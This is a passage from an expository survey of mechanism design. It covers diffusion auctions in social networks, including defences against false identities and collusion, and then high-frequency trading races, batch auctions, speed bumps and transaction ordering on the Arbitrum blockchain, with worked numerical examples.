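These models also assume that the seller can keep patient buyers waiting at no cost. Che and Choi (2025) study markets such as cloud computing, where holding buyers in a queue is costly and only their values are private. The best mechanism gives each unit to the highest-value buyer but admits newcomers only if their values exceed a threshold. This threshold rises as the queue grows and falls when more units are available. The seller can run the mechanism as a series of auctions with changing reserve prices, in which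 each buyer does best by bidding honestly, whatever the others do.

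## Buyers who can hide their contacts in a social network

When news of a sale spreads by word of mouth, buyers can influence who their rivals are, which a customer cannot do by misstating a deadline. *Mechanism Design in Social Networks* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first model of such a sale. In the model, a seller with one item can tell only her direct contacts about it. Each buyer who hears of the sale bids and chooses which of their own contacts to invite.

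A buyer's type consists of a value and a set of contacts. A buyer can invite all, some or none of these contacts, but cannot invite somebody they do not know. Researchers call an auction that spreads through such invitations a diffusion auction. It is truthful if every buyer does best by bidding their value and inviting everyone they know.

### Why a winner keeps quiet

Suppose Sofia is selling a piano and knows only Adam and Bea.

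| Buyer | Value | Can hear of the sale from |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 40 | Sofia |
| Bea | 30 | Sofia |
| Carl | 60 | Adam |
| Eve | 50 | Adam |
| Dina | 100 | Carl |

In a second-price auction, Adam wins if he tells nobody, paying 30 and gaining 10. If he tells Carl or Eve, they outbid him and he gains nothing. So he keeps quiet, and Dina never hears about the piano.

### Paying buyers for the people they bring

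The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule extends the second-price auction to many other settings. It gives the item to the highest bidder and charges each participant the loss its presence causes the others. Only the winner causes a loss in an ordinary auction, but in a network a buyer's presence can also benefit others, in which case the seller pays that buyer.

Buyer X depends on buyer Y if every chain of invitations from the seller to X passes through Y. Dina depends on Carl and Adam, so she would be missing from the auction if either stayed away. If everybody invites all their contacts, Dina wins and the payments are as follows.

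| Buyer | Highest bid if this buyer stayed away | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Dina | 60 | Pays 60 |
| Carl | 50 | Receives 100 − 50 = 50 |
| Adam | 30 | Receives 100 − 30 = 70 |
| Bea, Eve | 100 | None |

Adam now wants to invite people. An honest buyer's gain is the highest bid overall minus the highest bid if that buyer stayed away. Invitations can raise but never lower the first figure, and they don't affect the second. But Sofia collects 60 and pays out 120, so she gives up her piano and also loses 60. Li and colleagues show that the deficit can grow with the length of the chain. If l buyers stand in a line and only the last one values the item, with a value of 1, that buyer gets it for free and each of the other l − 1 buyers receives 1.

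Adam earns his reward only if there is no other route to Dina. If Bea also knows Carl and invites him, Adam receives nothing and Sofia gains 10 instead of losing 60. *The Referrer's Dilemma* (Jeong, 2020) shows that this pattern is general under VCG. More contacts never hurt an individual buyer, but if all buyers gain contacts, the buyers as a group are no better off and may be worse off, while the seller may benefit.

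### The Information Diffusion Mechanism

Li and colleagues' Information Diffusion Mechanism avoids the deficit by rewarding buyers for raising the price instead of the value achieved. It has four steps:

1. Find the highest bidder and list the buyers that bidder depends on, in order from the seller, with the highest bidder at the end. Here the list is Adam, Carl, Dina.
2. Go down the list. For each buyer, leave out the next person on the list and everyone who depends on that person. The first buyer with the highest remaining bid gets the item. If there is no such buyer, the highest bidder gets it.
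3. Charge the winner the highest bid among those who would take part without the winner.
4. Pay each buyer who comes before the winner on the list the difference between two figures: the highest bid without the next person, and the highest bid without the buyer. Nobody else pays or receives anything.

Without Carl and Dina, Eve's bid of 50 beats Adam's 40, so Adam does not get the piano. Without Dina, Carl's 60 is the highest bid, so Carl gets it. He pays Eve's bid of 50. Adam receives 50 − 30 = 20, and Sofia keeps 30.

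It is as if Adam had bought the piano for 30 and resold it to Carl for 50. Carl could resell it to Dina only at the highest bid without her, which is his own 60, so he would gain nothing by passing it on.

Each resale price along the list cancels against the next purchase price, so the seller receives the highest bid among buyers who would take part without the first person on the list. Those buyers include all the seller's other direct contacts, so she earns at least the second-highest bid among her direct contacts, the amount she would earn from a second-price auction for them alone. Both amounts are 30 in this example, but if Bea invited a friend who valued the piano at 45, Sofia would earn 45.

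### Why hiding a contact does not help

Bea and Eve are not on the list, and they earn nothing whoever they invite. Carl's price depends on the bids of people who would take part without him, so he pays 50 whether or not he tells Dina. For the same reason, Adam can't change his purchase price of 30. His resale price is the highest bid among people who would take part without the next person on the list, and hiding contacts can only remove bids from that group. If he hides Eve, Carl or both, he keeps the piano, pays 30 and gains 10 instead of 20.

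The price test for attributes would wrongly indicate a fault here, because hiding Eve lowers the bid Adam needs to win from 50 to 30. The test assumes that losers receive nothing, but Adam receives 20 when he invites Eve and loses. *Strategyproofness and Monotone Allocation of Auction in Social Networks* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that covers such payments. Neither a buyer's payment after winning nor the payment after losing may depend on the buyer's own bid or fall when the buyer hides contacts, and the winning payment minus the losing payment must equal the critical value. Adam pays 30 if he wins, whether or not he invites Eve. If he loses, he pays −20 if he has invited her and 0 if he has not.

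Selling several identical items turned out to be much harder, and two early designs that their inventors believed truthful were not. Takanashi, Kawasaki and colleagues (2019), in *Efficiency in Truthful Auctions via a Social Network*, found a case in which a buyer gains by inviting nobody under an extension of the Information Diffusion Mechanism. Guo and colleagues explain a similar failure in an auction that considers buyers in order of their distance from the seller. Their example has three items and six buyers:

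- If buyer D invites H, H's bid stops a buyer close to the seller from winning. Others buy all three items before D's turn.
- If D hides H, the close buyer wins an item. This leaves fewer items for the next buyers in line and raises the bids they need. They lose, and D buys the last item for 6.

Guo and colleagues fix the auction by making each buyer's threshold independent of who has already won. They also show how to find the truthful payments that raise the most revenue for two broad families of allocation rules, one in which inviting people lowers a buyer's chance of winning and one in which it raises that chance.

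Buyers may gain nothing by inviting their contacts, even when hiding them never helps. Carl gains nothing by telling Dina, and Bea would gain nothing by inviting a friend. The same is true of most buyers in a well-connected network, because the highest bidder can hear of the sale by many routes.

*Fair Diffusion Auctions* (Gu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes an auction that rewards more buyers. It draws the seller and the buyers in random order. A buyer who connects the seller to a higher bidder drawn earlier is paid the resulting increase in the best available value. When a single item is for sale, an honest buyer's expected earnings are at least half the average amount they add to the best value across all possible orders. However, the seller may pay rewards without selling anything. Suppose she knows only Ivan, who values the item at 0, and Ivan knows Judy, who values it at 1. If the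 order is Judy, the seller, then Ivan, Ivan receives 1 for connecting the seller to Judy, but the item stays unsold because Judy has already had her turn.

### What a truthful auction cannot promise

The Information Diffusion Mechanism gives the piano to Carl, although Dina values it more. The mechanism can do much worse. If Judy valued the item at 100, Ivan would still get it for nothing, and the value achieved would be 0.

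No truthful, individually rational auction without lotteries can rule out such cases unless the seller accepts a possible deficit. Suppose an auction promises at least 1% of the best possible value, and consider Ivan and Judy again:

- If Ivan hides Judy, he is the only bidder. The auction must sell to him at any positive bid, so he gets the item for nothing.
- If he invites Judy, who values the item at 100, she must win whenever his value is below 1. An Ivan with a value of 0.99 could have had the item free by keeping quiet, so he must receive at least 0.99 for losing. This reward cannot depend on his bid, or he would misstate his value. An Ivan with a value of 0 therefore receives it too.
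- Against an Ivan with a value of 0, Judy would win with any positive bid, so she pays nothing.

The seller pays out at least 0.99 and collects nothing. Takanashi and colleagues prove the case in which the auction guarantees 100% of the best value. As a compromise for sellers who can tolerate some deficit, they propose an auction that sells to the closest buyer whose bid is at least a share α of the highest bid. This auction guarantees that share of the best value, and its worst-case deficit is α times that of VCG.

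Another option is to give up truthful bidding. *A Truthful Referral Auction Over Networks* (Zhang and Tang, 2023) proposes an auction that always sells to the highest bidder and pays the buyers along the way as if each had resold the item. With honest bids, Dina would pay 60, Carl would receive 10, Adam would receive 20 and Sofia would keep 30. But Dina's price is Carl's bid, so if Carl bids 99, she pays 99 and he receives 49. If he outbids Dina, he wins the piano for 50 and still gains 10. Zhang and Tang assume that buyers know the highest value among the people they bring in. Without that knowledge, Carl would sometimes bid too high and win a piano that Dina values more. *The groupwise-pivotal referral auction* (Jeong and Lee, 2024) describes an auction that also gets honest referrals and gives buyers no reason to underbid, but doesn't rule out overbidding.

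### False identities

Buyers cannot invite strangers, but online they can easily open extra accounts, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. *Sybil-Proof Diffusion Auction in Social Networks* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to study these attacks in diffusion auctions. In its model, an attacker can link false accounts to one another and to the attacker's own contacts. Nobody else knows the accounts, so every chain of invitations to them passes through the attacker.

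Under VCG, Adam can insert a false account between himself and his friends. Dina's participation then depends on both Adam and the account, and Adam collects 60 through the account on top of his own 70.

Under the Information Diffusion Mechanism, Adam can invite a false account that bids 99. This raises the highest bid without Carl and Dina, and therefore his resale price, from 50 to 99. He receives 99 − 30 = 69 instead of 20, while Sofia still earns 30. In this case, the attack also moves the piano to Dina, who values it most and pays 99, and leaves Carl with nothing.

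Adam risks little by guessing. If the false account outbids Dina, it wins the piano, but its payment and Adam's reward largely cancel out. He pays 30 in total for a piano worth 40 to him, a gain of 10.

### Auctions that resist false identities

The seller can defend against false accounts by ignoring any account she can't confirm is real. She knows that her direct contacts are real. Anyone whom two confirmed buyers can reach by entirely separate routes must also be real, because every route to a false account passes through its creator.

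Chen and colleagues show that deleting the suspects gives buyers a new reason to hide contacts. In their example, a buyer wins and pays 9, the bid of a rival who heard of the sale from two people, one of them the winner. If the winner does not invite that rival, the rival hears of the sale from only one person and becomes a suspect. The auctioneer then deletes the rival's bid, and the winner pays 7.

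Their Sybil tax mechanism keeps the suspects in the auction but prevents them from raising the reward of anyone who might have created them. It follows a chain of resales, as before. The next buyer's purchase price depends partly on suspects' bids, but the amount credited to the reseller depends only on bids that cannot come from the reseller's own false accounts. The seller keeps the difference as a tax.

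For Adam, only Bea's bid passes this check. He could resell the piano for only 30, so he keeps it and pays 30. If he valued it at 20, he would pass it on. Carl would pay 50, and Sofia would keep the full 50 instead of 30. Adam would earn nothing, because he would both buy and sell at 30.

Resellers earn nothing under this rule unless the seller has outside evidence that particular buyers are real, for example because they are public figures. Buyers therefore have no incentive to invite people, although doing so doesn't hurt them. Chen and colleagues' second design, the Sybil cluster mechanism, gives some buyers an incentive. If several routes lead to the same confirmed buyer, the auctioneer picks one route at random and credits the resellers on it with bringing that buyer in. In an example with 13 buyers, two resellers earn 2 and 5 instead of nothing, and the seller's revenue falls from 29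 to 22.

If buyers are honest, the Sybil tax mechanism earns the seller at least as much as the Information Diffusion Mechanism, but the item may go to somebody who values it less. In Sofia's case, it goes to Adam, who values it at 40, instead of Carl, who values it at 60. Chen and colleagues prove that no auction that resists false identities and avoids deficits can guarantee any positive share of the best value. As Ivan and Judy show, however, this is already true of truthful auctions without lotteries, so the limit is not specific to auctions that resist false identities. Chen and colleagues also find that no design of this kind is best, because for any one of them, another achieves many times more value on some network.

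In simulations with 100 buyers, both designs clearly beat a second-price auction among the seller's direct contacts. They came close to the best possible value, especially in dense networks, where more buyers have several routes to the sale and fewer are suspects. The Sybil tax mechanism earned the most revenue, and the Sybil cluster mechanism earned slightly less than the Information Diffusion Mechanism. All the simulated buyers were honest, even in the auctions that reward false accounts, so the results do not measure how much damage an attack would do.

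### Letting chance decide

*Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a lottery to avoid the problem with Ivan and Judy. The auction requires a known upper limit on values, say 100. It puts the buyers in a line, closest to the seller first, and breaks ties at random. If a buyer's bid b is above m, the highest bid earlier in the line, the buyer wins with probability (b − m)/100 and pays (b + m)/2 to the first buyer in the line. The first buyer gets the item with the remaining probability.

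For a buyer with value v, the average gain is

**(b − m)/100 × (v − (b + m)/2) = (v(b − m) − (b² − m²)/2)/100.**

This is largest at b = v, so honest bidding is best. False accounts do not help, because the gains from a series of rising bids add up to the gain from the last one alone. For instance, a buyer with a value of 60 who bids honestly after a bid of 40 has a 20% chance of winning at 50, for an average gain of 2. If the buyer bids 50 from a false account and then 60 from a real one, they have a 10% chance of winning at 45 and a 10% chance of winning at 55, for an average gain of 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.

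The first buyer in the line also pays the seller a fee of h²/200, where h is the highest bid among the buyers who would still take part if the first buyer were absent. The results for Sofia's piano use a limit of 100 and are averages over the lottery's outcomes.

| Auction | Value achieved | Adam's gain | Sofia's revenue | Can false accounts pay off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, direct contacts only | 40 | 10 | 30 | No |
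| VCG | 100 | 70 | −60 | Yes |
| Information Diffusion Mechanism | 60 | 20 | 30 | Yes |
| Sybil tax mechanism | 40 | 10 | 30 | No |
| Lottery | 66 | 27 | 27 | No |

The lottery guarantees an average value of at least H²/200, where H is the highest value. This is half of H if H is 100, but only 5% of H if H is 10, so the guarantee is weak when the limit is far above H.

Buyers can also lose money in individual draws. If Bea comes first in the line, she pays a fee of 50. She gains 4.5 on average because she may receive a large payment from Dina, but if she wins the piano herself, she pays 50 for something worth 30 to her. Zhang and colleagues describe a way to spread the fee across outcomes so that honest buyers never lose money.

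They also extend the lottery to several items, in two versions. The first guarantees a share of the best value, but buyers can exploit it with false accounts. The second resists false accounts but lacks that guarantee.

### Buyers who work together

Real buyers can also coordinate. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, rescaled here, a seller knows two friends who each value an item at 10. Both know a third buyer who values it at 100. Under the Information Diffusion Mechanism, the third buyer wins and pays 10, and the friends get nothing. If one friend stays away and the other takes part but invites nobody, the one who takes part gets the item for free, and the two can share the gain of 10.

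Zhang and Tang argue that collusion limits what any seller can earn. If Sofia tried to collect more than 30, Adam, Carl, Eve and Dina would do better by posing as a single buyer, who has to beat only Bea's 30, and sharing the savings. The Sybil tax mechanism exceeds this limit when Adam values the piano at 20, because Sofia then earns 50. It therefore resists false identities but not collusion.

Zhang and colleagues make their lottery resistant to collusion by excluding some bids from the fee calculation. They exclude bids from anyone connected to the first buyer by a route that does not pass through the seller, since those people could collude. In the case of the two friends, this excludes everybody's bids, so the seller earns nothing.

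## Stock exchanges and the race to arrive first

Adam could profit by controlling who else heard about Sofia's piano. On a stock exchange, the fastest traders learn the same news at almost the same moment, and the profit goes to whoever acts on it first. To gain a few millionths of a second, they pay for microwave links between cities, specialised hardware and space next to the exchange's computers.

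### Price first, then arrival time

Most stock exchanges run a continuous order book. Traders post limit orders, which are offers to buy or sell a number of shares at a stated price or better, and can cancel them at any time. A new order trades immediately if it matches an order in the book, and otherwise waits there. Orders at the best price trade first, and among orders at the same price, the oldest trades first. The exchange's computer processes the orders and cancellations for each stock one at a time, in the order it receives them.

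Suppose two traders each try to buy the only shares on offer, 1,000 at 1,001p. The first to arrive gets them all at that price, even if it is ahead by less than a microsecond (µs), a millionth of a second. The other gets nothing, even if it bids more. In the price test, the threshold for these shares is 1,001p for the first trader and infinite for the second. Traders therefore gain by arriving earlier whenever the extra speed costs less than the shares are worth to them above 1,001p.

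### Who pays for speed

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) explains where this profit comes from. In its model, a trading firm acts as market maker by posting prices at which it will buy and sell a share, and it earns the difference, called the spread, from ordinary investors. When a public signal changes the share's value, the market maker tries to cancel its outdated quote, while other firms try to trade against that quote before it is cancelled, which is called sniping. Everyone has the same information, but the exchange must process one firm's message first.

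In this example, a share is worth 1,000p, and a market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at 999p each and sell 1,000 at 1,001p each. Each day, 400 investors trade 1,000 shares each, and the share's value jumps 100 times, by 5p up or down each time. Four other firms are exactly as fast as the market maker and try to snipe its quotes.

- The market maker earns 1p a share from investors, or £4,000 a day.
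- Each jump makes the outdated quote worth 4p a share, or £40, to a sniper. The market maker cancels in time in one race out of five, so it loses 80 races and £3,200, leaving £800.
- Each sniper wins 20 races a day, which also earns it £800.

No firm would do better by changing roles, so this spread is stable. In general, the market maker's margin h on each share satisfies

**investor trades × h = jumps × (size of jump − h)**,

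which here is 400 × 1 = 100 × 4. The model has no private information and no other costs, so without sniping, competition would reduce the spread to zero. Investors therefore pay the whole £4,000.

Firms spend this money on speed. If keeping up costs each firm £800 a day, five firms break even. If the cost halves, ten firms can compete, and together they still spend £4,000. With five firms, a sniper that gets one microsecond ahead of its rivals wins all 100 races and earns £4,000 instead of £800. Once the rivals catch up, each firm again earns an equal share of the same £4,000 but has spent more on equipment.

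Budish and colleagues found this pattern in trading between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. The typical price gap lasted 97 ms in 2005 and 7 ms in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. They estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

### Finding races in London

Ordinary market records include completed trades and successful cancellations, but not the attempts that came too late, so they don't show that a race took place or who lost it. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used the full message traffic between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the error messages sent to losers, in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain the data for them. The sample has 2.2 billion messages about the shares in the FTSE 350, an index of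 Britain's largest listed companies, over 43 trading days in August to October 2015. A single clock at the outer edge of the exchange's system recorded the time of every arrival.

The researchers counted a race when four conditions held:

1. At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
2. Either all of them tried to trade, or some tried to trade and others to cancel.
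3. At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
4. The messages arrived so close together that the second participant could not have been reacting to the first.

For the last condition, they added the fastest reaction they observed, 29 µs, to the time the exchange took to process the first message, typically about 150 µs, and capped the total at 500 µs.

The average share in the FTSE 100, which covers the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the first loser by 46 µs, and the most common margin was only 5 to 10 µs. Races took up 0.043 seconds of a share's trading day but accounted for 22% of its trading volume. Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the sniping but provided only 42% of the quotes that snipers hit, which means much of the money came from slower firms.

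The average race was worth only about £2, but profits from races across the sample came to £132,000 a day, or £42 for every £1 million traded. Aquilina and colleagues also divided these profits by the volume traded outside races, which gives £53 per £1 million. The cost of trading, measured by the spread investors actually paid, was a little over £300 per £1 million. The researchers conclude that eliminating these races would cut this cost by 17%. If the ratio of profits to volume were the same elsewhere, races would be worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

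### Objections to the cost estimate

FIA EPTA (2020), a lobby group for European trading firms, published seven objections to an earlier version of the study. It criticised the definition of latency arbitrage (profiting from public news by being faster), the age of the data, the extrapolation to other countries, the profit calculation, the time horizon, the assumptions about how markets work and the description of the cost as a "tax".

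The definition of a race matters. Only about 30% of the races include an attempt to cancel a quote, although the original model always has one. Aquilina and colleagues respond with a version of the model in which slower firms also post quotes and always get sniped. About 12% of races seem to start without outside news, when someone posts an unusually attractive new price. Firms then race to trade with that person, but nobody is punished for failing to update an old quote.

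The 2021 version also reports how the results change with the definition of a race.

| Definition of a race | Races per FTSE 100 share per day | Share of all volume | Profit per £1 million traded | Fall in trading costs without races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 participants within 50 µs | 297 | 10% | £20 | 7% |
| At least 3 participants, original time limit | 229 | 12% | £29 | 10% |
| Main estimate | 537 | 21% | £42 | 17% |
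| At least 2 participants within 500 µs | 720 | 35% | £60 | 28% |
| At least 2 participants within 3 ms | 800 | 44% | £74 | 42% |

The estimate for London is uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction. The longer windows may include traders who were reacting to the first message, while the shortest miss slower firms that were also racing.

Profits also depend on when they are measured. The researchers compare the price in the race with the market price shortly afterwards. Using the market price 100 ms later, 20% of races lost money, and using the price ten seconds later, 29% did. The researchers include these losses in the average but do not subtract what firms spend on speed, so the result is profit before those costs.

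Extrapolating from London to other markets and years is harder to defend. Race profits in London rose almost in proportion to daily trading volume, which alone explains 81% of their daily variation. But the ratio of profits to volume may differ in New York, where the same shares trade on many more exchanges, and it may have changed since 2015. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that they do not adjust for differences between countries. Their worldwide range of $2.3–8.4 billion for 2018 reflects only different definitions of a race, so the true uncertainty is wider.

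There is evidence that market makers bear the cost, though calling it a tax is partly a matter of taste. On average, market makers, including the fastest firms, lost money on the quotes that others hit in races and made a modest profit on other trades. How much investors would save without races depends on whether competition forces market makers to pass on the savings, as the model assumes.

### Equal cables

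Exchanges already control part of the route that orders take. They rent out space for traders' computers in their own data centres, which is called co-location, and can give every customer a cable of the same length. Light takes about 5 billionths of a second to travel a metre of fibre, so a trader whose cable was 20 metres shorter would be about 100 billionths of a second ahead.

Cables of equal length stop traders from gaining by moving around inside the building. They don't affect how quickly news reaches the building or how quickly a trader's computer responds to it. A firm with a microwave link from Chicago still learns of a change in futures prices before a firm that relies on fibre, and can send its order sooner. The operator of the delay-weighted bandwidth auction also cannot control when bidders send their bids, though bidders there profit by waiting.

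Even with equal cables, luck can affect who wins a race, because London's exchange receives messages through several parallel gateways that take slightly different times to process them. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange's outer edge after the first losing one. A trader could try to exploit this by sending copies of an order through several gateways, but Aquilina and colleagues found no sign that anyone did, perhaps because the exchange would easily notice.

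Exchanges also have a financial reason not to end the race. They sell co-location and fast data feeds, so they collect part of what traders spend on speed.

### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders and match them in frequent batch auctions, for example every tenth of a second. At the end of each interval, the exchange finds a single price at which supply meets demand, and everyone who trades pays or receives that price. An order that arrives 1 ms into the interval has no advantage over one that arrives 90 ms into it.

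Suppose the share's value jumps from 1,000p to 1,005p midway through an interval. The market maker has tens of milliseconds to cancel its offer at 1,001p, so being a few microseconds slower than a sniper does not matter. If it fails to cancel, the snipers have to compete on price. Each would rather pay 1,004p than lose the shares to a rival, so they bid the price up to about 1,005p, and the market maker loses almost nothing.

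A small advantage in speed still helps if news arrives just before the batch closes. If one firm reacts 0.1 ms faster than the market maker, it can exploit news that arrives in one particular 0.1 ms of each 100 ms interval, or one time in a thousand. If news makes the price jump 100 times a day, the firm gets one such opportunity every ten days on average. If two or more firms are that fast, competition between them removes most of the profit from these opportunities.

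As in other auctions that close at a fixed time, a faster connection also lets traders submit their orders later, when they know slightly more. The exchange can make waiting riskier by closing the auction at a random time, but a faster connection still helps.

The estimated 17% saving comes from data on continuous trading, not from an exchange that adopted batch auctions. Exchanges that have used them offer only indirect evidence. Cboe has run short auctions in Europe since 2015, but alongside continuous trading, so traders choose which orders to send to the auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange used batches several seconds long for many years but switched to continuous trading in 2020.

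### Honest prices are a separate problem

Batching removes most of the profit from arriving first, but traders can still gain by misstating their demand. Suppose Ana wants two shares and values each at 1,010p, while Ben wants one and values it at 1,008p. Two sellers have one share each and will accept 1,000p. The exchange chooses the lowest price that balances supply and demand. If everyone is honest, the price is 1,008p, and Ana buys both shares for a total gain of 4p. If she asks for only one, Ben gets the other, the price falls to 1,000p and she gains 10p, regardless of when her order arrives within the batch.

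The VCG rule, which charges participants for the losses they cause others, would remove this temptation. Ana would pay 2,008p for both shares and gain 12p. But to keep the sellers honest too, the exchange would have to pay each of them 1,010p, leaving it 12p short. Batching does not create the problem, since a large investor on a continuous exchange has the same reason to hide how much it wants to buy.

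### Speed bumps

An exchange can also keep continuous trading and delay some messages. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through about 60 km of coiled fibre, which delays them by 350 µs. If the delay applied equally to everything, the fastest sniper would still win. IEX therefore does not delay updates to its pegged orders, whose prices automatically follow the best prices on other exchanges.

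Suppose a sniper's message reaches the exchange 20 µs after a signal, and the market maker's cancellation arrives 5 µs later. The exchange needs 200 µs to detect that prices have moved elsewhere.

| Rule | Sniper's order takes effect | Old quote disappears | Does the sniper win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 20 µs | 25 µs | Yes |
| 350 µs delay for all messages | 370 µs | 375 µs | Yes |
| The same delay, but the exchange updates pegged orders | 370 µs | 200 µs | No |
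| 350 µs delay only for orders that would trade immediately | 370 µs | 25 µs | No |

Sniping a pegged order on IEX becomes unprofitable if the exchange detects the new price in time, but traders can still profit from sniping ordinary limit orders and from reacting to signals that IEX does not track. For example, if futures in Chicago move before the share's price has changed on any exchange, IEX has no new price to copy.

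Delaying only the orders that would trade immediately protects all quotes, as long as the market maker can react within the delay. In the London data, Aquilina and colleagues found almost three times as many races that included an attempt to cancel when they extended the time limit to 3 ms. Many of these market makers might have cancelled in time if snipers had faced a 3 ms delay, though some may have been cancelling because they had seen the race happen.

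This kind of delay also gives market makers an advantage. If an investor sends orders to several exchanges, a market maker can see the first trades elsewhere and withdraw its quote while the investor's order is still waiting. The investor may then be unable to trade at the posted price.

Regulators have treated the two kinds of delay differently. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved IEX as an exchange in 2016. In 2020, it rejected Cboe's plan to delay only orders that would trade immediately on its EDGA exchange, because Cboe had not shown that this was fair to the traders it slowed down. That year, the SEC also let IEX offer a limit order that the exchange reprices when a formula predicts that the market is about to move. An appeals court upheld that decision in 2022. The US derivatives regulator has been more permissive. In 2019, it allowed a 3 ms delay on orders that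 would trade immediately in gold and silver futures.

### American trading rules in 2026

The SEC's trade-through rule affects how exchanges with delays or batches compete. It prevents an exchange from trading at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange. In June 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing it, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called the rule "a grave misstep" (Law360, *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*). A senior SEC official expects the rule to end in the first quarter of 2027 (Gayed, 2026, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*). Other changes to the same rulebook, Regulation NMS, could also come early that year (Lyudvig, 2026, *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*).

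The rule protects only quotes that other traders can access immediately. To approve IEX, the SEC had to decide that a delay of 350 µs was short enough to count as immediate. Without the rule, an exchange would have no such protection to lose by using longer delays or batches, and it would not have to check its prices against quotes elsewhere that change every few microseconds. But brokers would no longer have to respect its quote when it had the best price, so a new exchange might find it harder to attract trades.

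Abolishing the rule might reduce the races that occur when a share's price changes on one exchange and traders rush to the others, but only if the number of exchanges falls. Races within a single order book would continue.

### Exchanges in the cloud

Nasdaq, the London Stock Exchange and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange have all expressed interest in moving to cloud computing, where they can no longer give traders cables of equal length. Customers share the provider's network, and delays vary unpredictably from one message to the next. *DBO* (2023) proposes a system called Delivery Based Ordering, which corrects for these differences afterwards. It ranks orders by how long each trader took to respond after receiving the exchange's data, instead of by when the orders arrive.

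Suppose one trader receives a price update after 40 µs and responds in 10 µs, while another receives it after 90 µs and responds in 8 µs. If their orders take equally long to travel back, the first trader's order arrives 48 µs earlier. Delivery Based Ordering puts the second trader's order first because that trader responded faster. In a test on ordinary machines in a public cloud, the system handled 125,000 trades a second and kept its delay below 100 µs for 99.9% of them.

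A trader therefore gains nothing from a lucky position in the cloud provider's network, but still gains by responding 2 µs faster. The system recreates the fairness of equal-length cables, but also the incentive to invest in faster hardware. To reduce that incentive, a cloud exchange would also have to adopt batches or delays.

The ranking also depends on an accurate record of when each trader received the data. A trader who could make the data appear to arrive 5 µs later than it did would seem to have responded 5 µs faster, so the exchange has to record delivery times where traders cannot tamper with them. If the news comes from outside, such as a price change on another exchange, the time since this exchange's last update does not show how quickly anyone reacted to the news, so a trader with a faster link to the other exchange keeps its advantage.

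## Transaction ordering on the Arbitrum blockchain

Cloud exchanges can correct for advantages in network position, but their traders still compete to respond fastest. Since April 2025, the Arbitrum blockchain has instead tried two ways of selling priority.

Arbitrum processes transactions for users of Ethereum, a larger and slower blockchain, and later records the results there. A computer called the sequencer receives all transactions privately, sets their order and publishes a block of them every 250 ms. Nobody else sees a transaction until its position is set, so traders cannot jump ahead of a particular customer's trade, but they can still race to respond to news.

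Suppose the cryptocurrency ether (ETH) costs $3,000 on Binance, a conventional exchange, and on a decentralised exchange, a program on Arbitrum that sets prices by formula. If the Binance price jumps to $3,010, the program keeps quoting about $3,000 until somebody trades with it. Unlike a market maker on a conventional exchange, the program cannot try to cancel an outdated quote, so the first trader to reach it takes the profit.

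Until April 2025, the sequencer processed transactions first come, first served, so traders had reason to put their servers as close to it as possible. Because messages to the sequencer pass through public networks with random delays, traders could also send several copies of a transaction to improve the chance that one would arrive before competing transactions. The other copies fail, or "revert", and the trader pays a small fee for each.

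Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, work out how many copies traders send. With N equally fast traders, a prize of V and a cost of C per copy, each sends

**(N − 1)V / (N²C)** copies.

If five traders compete for $10 and each copy costs 10 cents, each trader sends 16 copies. One more copy would raise a trader's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth the 10 cents it costs. The sequencer receives 80 copies, of which 79 fail, and the traders together spend $8 to win $10.

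### Buying time with a payment

Mamageishvili, Kelkar and colleagues (2023), in *Buying Time*, proposed letting traders pay for an earlier place. Several of them worked at Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum. Under their rule, a transaction that arrives at time t with a payment of b gets the score

**π(b) − t, where π(b) = g × b/(b + c)**,

and the highest score goes first. Here g is the most time that money can buy, and c sets the price, since a payment of c buys half of g. The limit lets the sequencer settle the order quickly, because no payment can overtake a transaction that arrived more than g earlier. Each score also depends only on the transaction itself, so nobody can reverse the order of two transactions by adding a third.

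Let g be 500 ms and c be $1, and suppose trader A's transaction arrives 50 ms before trader B's.

| A pays | Time A buys | B must pay more than |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 ms | $0.11 |
| $1 | 250 ms | $1.50 |
| $4 | 400 ms | $9.00 |
| $9 | 450 ms | B cannot win |

Arrival time therefore still matters. Each additional millisecond costs more to overcome than the last. If A arrives 50 ms before B, B must pay 11 cents to overcome that lead when A pays nothing, but $5 more than A when A pays $4. Unlike bidders in the delay-weighted bandwidth auction, A has no reason to hold its transaction back, because arriving earlier always raises its score.

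The payments are not truthful bids, because everybody pays, including traders who arrive too late to profit. Each trader therefore has to weigh its payment against its chance of winning. If two equally fast traders have values spread evenly between $0 and $1, in equilibrium a trader with value v pays v²/2, so one who values the opportunity at 80 cents pays 32 cents. If a trader with value v instead paid w²/2, it would win with probability w and gain wv − w²/2 on average, which is largest at w = v. Paying v²/2 is its best choice only if the other trader follows the same formula.

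Unequal speed distorts the result. If B is 50 ms behind A, it has to pay 11 cents to draw level when A pays nothing. At a value of 33 cents, B would have a one-in-three chance of winning, worth 11 cents, which only covers that payment. Neither trader therefore pays anything when its value is below 33 cents. If both values are below 33 cents, A wins even if B's is higher. If the gap is only 5 ms, this cutoff falls to 10 cents.

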